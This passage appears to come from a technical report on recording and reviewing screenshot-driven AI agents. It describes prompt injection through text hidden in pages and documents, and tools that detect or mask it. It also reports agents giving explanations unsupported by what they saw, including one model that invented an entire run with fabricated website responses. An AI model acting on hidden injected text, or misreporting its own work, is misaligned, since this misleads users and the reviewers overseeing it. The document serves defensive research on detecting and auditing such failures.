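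The usual objection to this practice is that the reader may share the agent's weaknesses. This matters when the goal is to find out what was on the screen, and a different model and a conventional text-recognition program are safer for that purpose. But the agent's own model is probably the best reader for estimating what the agent read, because it has the same weaknesses. The estimate is still rough. When the 4B reader read the same screen twice, the two lists contained different elements 30.7% of the time.

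Training the reader on about 2,000 labelled screenshots cut its error rate on the simulated platform from 25.6% to 1.6%. On real Android apps, the same method cut it only from 36.7% to 27.5%, and it did not help on apps missing from the training set. A company whose agents always use the same few applications could therefore train a good reader with a small set of labelled screenshots, but an agent that browses the web at large would need a more general one.

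The flags for small and faint text are only a proposal. A program can measure both properties from the pixels, but the threshold is hard to choose. W3C's accessibility minimum for contrast, for example, would flag every pale disabled button. Sorting the list to put the smallest and faintest items first may work better than flagging items below a threshold.

### Saving the page behind the picture

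A copy of the DOM and accessibility tree records content that doesn't appear in the screenshot. The application has to save the copy at the same moment as the screenshot, because pages keep changing. In their survey of the web, Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page's scripts to finish, which a working agent can't always do. The copy should also include embedded frames (pages within the page). Han's software at first monitored only the main page, so it reported that nothing had changed when a click worked inside a frame.

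For each element, the application can also record the computed visibility, which is whether the browser actually displayed it. Xu and Wang's software counts an element as visible if it meets four conditions:

- the page's styling does not hide it;
- its opacity is at least 5%;
- at least 3 pixels of its width and height are within the screen and not cut off;
- nothing opaque covers it.

It also drops text whose contrast ratio is below 1.08:1.

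To test these rules, the team hid one listed element at a time and checked whether the screenshot changed. Across 240 screens with 10,571 elements, hiding 10 of the elements changed nothing, and hiding another 79, all faint text, changed the screenshot only slightly. A recheck after a software fix found 3 elements that changed nothing when hidden and 200 that made only a slight change. So the lists contained almost nothing invisible. The evidence that they left out nothing visible is weaker, since it comes from close inspection of a few dozen screens.

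A log should keep the measurements as well as the verdict. For example, this software would drop grey 247 text on a white background, which a person could probably read. Other tools use different criteria. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a prototype defence for browser agents, checks opacity and font size but not yet contrast.

Saved accessibility trees help automatic verifiers find evidence for their verdicts. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that lists a task's requirements after a run has ended, then searches for evidence on each. On recorded web tasks, it could settle 33% of runs from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had the trees. Its accuracy was 80.0% either way, presumably because it fell back on a quick first impression for the runs it could not settle. With trees alone, it settled 85% of runs, but its accuracy dropped to 76.7%, so the trees did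 not replace the screenshots.

### Comparing the page with the picture

With both records saved, software can look for text that is in one but not the other. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, does this for PDF and HTML documents. It takes a passage of the document's text, renders the area where that passage should appear, runs text recognition on the image, and reports any missing words. The method does not depend on how the text was hidden. Tesseract, the text recognition program it uses, can read letters that people can't see, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas first.

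PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. It raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, a rate of 0.092%. Checking a paper on a laptop took 68 seconds on average.

This rate is very low in large part because PhantomLint compares only passages that resemble one of ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". It would not check a hidden sentence stating that the 9:10 train is cancelled. Without the phrase filter, the tool would catch such sentences, but it would also flag every closed menu.

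The detection rate is also inflated, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for similar phrases. Only two of the six documents with visible prompts were web pages, too few to give a useful false-alarm rate for the web.

Searching for phrases without checking whether the text is visible produces many false alarms. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection and, after some automatic filtering, had 123 candidates left. They judged 116 to be false alarms, many of them posts by people reporting or discussing prompt injection. Those discussions are visible to readers, so comparing the text with the rendered page would have cleared most of them.

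Most disagreements between page and picture are harmless:

| Disagreement | Common harmless cause | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the page only | A label for screen readers, a closed menu, or text below the viewport | Computed visibility, and whether the agent received the words |
| Words in the picture only | Text inside a photo or chart | The picture at full size |
| Different words in the same place | The site's own font, or a recognition error | The picture at full size |

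Labels for screen readers are supposed to be invisible to sighted people. A magnifying-glass icon, for example, may carry the label "Search", which blind users depend on. A monitor that treated all invisible text as suspicious would penalise sites for being accessible.

Characters that need a site's custom font appear correctly in a screenshot but are wrong in the page text. On one site Han studied, these characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the task asked for. Han's tool for reading page text replaces each one with a question mark and reports how many it replaced, so the rest of the line stays usable.

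Matching the two records is also difficult. The same tool looks up page text near a given label, and one short label matched 124 elements. The agent used the tool in five of six targeted tasks but corrected none of them. Saving each element's position would make matching easier because a program could then compare words in the same place.

### Removing what no user could see

Filtering happens before the agent reads the page, so it can prevent an error instead of explaining one afterwards. It addresses content that is not in the screenshot's pixels. The best evidence comes from GitHub, where removing hidden comments stopped every attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed.

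The same filter would delete a lot of useful text, including the hidden messages that GitHub projects leave for their own agents. On a web page, a button with only an icon may have no name except its invisible label, and an agent that works from text needs that name. A filter could keep labels attached to visible buttons and remove free-standing hidden sentences, but anyone who controls the page could still hide instructions in a label.

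Filtering the DOM doesn't remove faint text from the screenshot. To do that, the software has to alter the page before capturing it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach but sorts content by trust rather than visibility. It replaces parts of the page that outsiders may have written, such as advertisements, comments and reviews, with labelled placeholders. The agent therefore doesn't receive any instructions in those parts, whether or not a person could have seen them.

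That protection depends on sorting the page correctly, and an agent asked to compare reviews needs the text that the method would mask. Masking also creates a new difference, because the user still sees the text hidden from the agent. An application that filters or masks pages should therefore save both the altered version that the agent received and whatever it removed.

### Checking the click and the result

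The practices so far concern what the agent read in the screenshot. Reviewers can also check what the agent did. This can catch some consequences of the difference between what the agent and the reviewer perceive, but it doesn't remove that difference.

Liu and colleagues tested a check on click targets that runs outside the agent. Before each click, a small program crops the screenshot around the target and compares the crop with reference images of permitted and restricted controls. A second part compares the agent's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions, and can also block the click. The team used 260 screenshots from professional software, with one correct click and three simulated misses for each. The program blocked 87.4% of the misses and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. It took about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor.

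At that rate, an agent that makes 50 correct clicks would face five or six needless blocks. The image comparison also caught none of the dangerous plain grey buttons in a test of 20 scenarios. The reasoning check caught them all, but only because the agent's reasoning revealed the danger. An agent that books the 9:40 because it believes the 9:10 is cancelled clicks an ordinary button for a harmless-sounding reason, so neither check would block the click.

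A stronger check examines the state of the machine after the run. The verifier built by Sun and colleagues can open files, query applications' databases and read settings, as well as look at the screen. It gives no verdict when the evidence is insufficient, which the table counts as a verdict of failure. The baseline is a model that judged each run from the instruction and the final screenshot.

| Test environment | Accuracy, final screenshot | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failed runs passed, final screenshot | Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
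|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

In one Android run, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three. The judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run, although the phone's media library contained all three clips.

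Access to stored data seems to account for much of the improvement. On the Android tasks, the verifier decided 45% of runs when it could use only the screen, and its accuracy was 77.0%. Every additional correct decision it made with full access relied on a file or database. Still, adding a visual check to repeated data checks raised agreement with the reference labels in a further test.

The method needs a machine that the verifier can read freely, such as a company's own test phone. A reviewer has no such access to a railway's booking system. The method also takes about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens per Android run. Most importantly, a database entry can show that the agent booked the 9:40 train, but not why. State checks help explain the choice only if the reviewer already knows which belief to test, for example by looking up whether the 9:10 is running.

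### The agent's own explanation

The easiest way to find out what an agent read is to ask it or look at the reasoning it wrote during the task, but its account may be wrong. Nam and colleagues found that an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash gave acceptable-looking answers to 83.2% of tasks, but the screens it saw fully supported only 48.6%. In 12.7% of tasks, the agent had never seen the evidence its answer required. Three people reviewed those 27 runs and unanimously confirmed 25. The agents date from May 2026, so the rates may have changed.

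In a similar case, an agent had to recommend a beginner's course in data analysis. It stayed on the site's home page, waited twice, and then described one course's curriculum in detail. The course was real and the advice was reasonable, but the details did not come from the screen.

Han saw a more extreme case, in which the model wrote an entire run in a single reply, including invented responses from the website, and submitted an answer at the first step. A log of only the model's text would have looked like a normal run.

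Sun and colleagues handle this by separating observations from claims. A file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after an action can establish that something happened. The agent's statement that it finished the task can guide the search for evidence, but it can't establish that a requirement was met. The same rule would suit human reviewers, but it does not solve the opposite problem, in which text influences an agent that never mentions the text.

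### Private data in full records

A saved DOM may contain secrets that the screenshot lacks. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of leaks through public collections of web addresses, searched hidden form fields and page metadata because they can hold access tokens and document identifiers that the page does not display.

*PerceptFence* (2026) tests redaction on screens a support engineer might share with an assistant, such as a customer's record or a terminal showing passwords. Each screen appears in dark and light versions, at three text sizes, and with and without compression. This kind of redaction relies on text recognition, so a misread password may stay in the image, where a person or a better model can still read it.

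If the application redacts the screen before the agent sees it, the agent and the reviewer at least see the same thing. If it redacts only the log, the reviewer sees less than the agent did, and the missing part may be what prompted the agent's action. A company could keep the full record under restricted access for a short period and give most reviewers a redacted copy, but that means storing the most sensitive version.

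### A record of one step

Suppose the agent in the train example receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and chooses the 9:40 although the user asked for the earliest train. The tree contains the sentence "The 9:10 is cancelled", which the page does not display. A minimal record of that step could look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry | Status of the practice |
|---|---|---|
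| Configuration | Model version; screenshots capped at 1440×810; accessibility tree included | Proposed |
| Model input image | PNG, 1440×810 | Tested for click accuracy, not for review (Han) |
| Original screenshot | PNG, 1920×1080, in a viewer with zoom and contrast enhancement | Proposed |
| Text sent to the model | The tree, including "The 9:10 is cancelled" | Tested with an automatic verifier (Sun and colleagues) |
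| Computed visibility | That sentence: not displayed | Tested on a simulated phone platform (Xu and Wang) |
| Text in the picture | 41 items with positions; "Non-refundable" flagged as small and faint | List tested with automatic judges (Nam and colleagues); flags proposed |
| Page and picture compared | One sentence in the page only | Tested on documents (Murray); proposed for live pages |
| Action | Click at (459, 291), scaled to (612, 388); the crop shows "Select 9:40" | Target check tested on simulated misses (Liu and colleagues) |
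| Result | 9:40 booked; the railway's timetable lists the 9:10 as running | Tested on machines the verifier could read (Sun and colleagues); proposed for outside services |
| Agent's explanation | "The 9:10 is cancelled", marked as a claim | Part of a tested verifier (Sun and colleagues) |
| Earlier input | Links to the previous screenshots and text still in the model's input | Proposed |

The record shows that the agent received a false statement that the page did not display. The agent referred to this statement in its explanation, but that does not prove the statement caused the click.

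The reviewer can test whether the sentence affected the model's choice by sending the saved input to the same model ten times with the sentence and ten times without it. If the model chooses the 9:40 nine times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence almost certainly made the difference. Nakibly and Babo made the same kind of comparison in their replays, but its routine use in reviewing agents that work from screenshots is still a proposal. The test requires everything the model received at that step, so it can't be run from a log that is missing the earlier screenshots.
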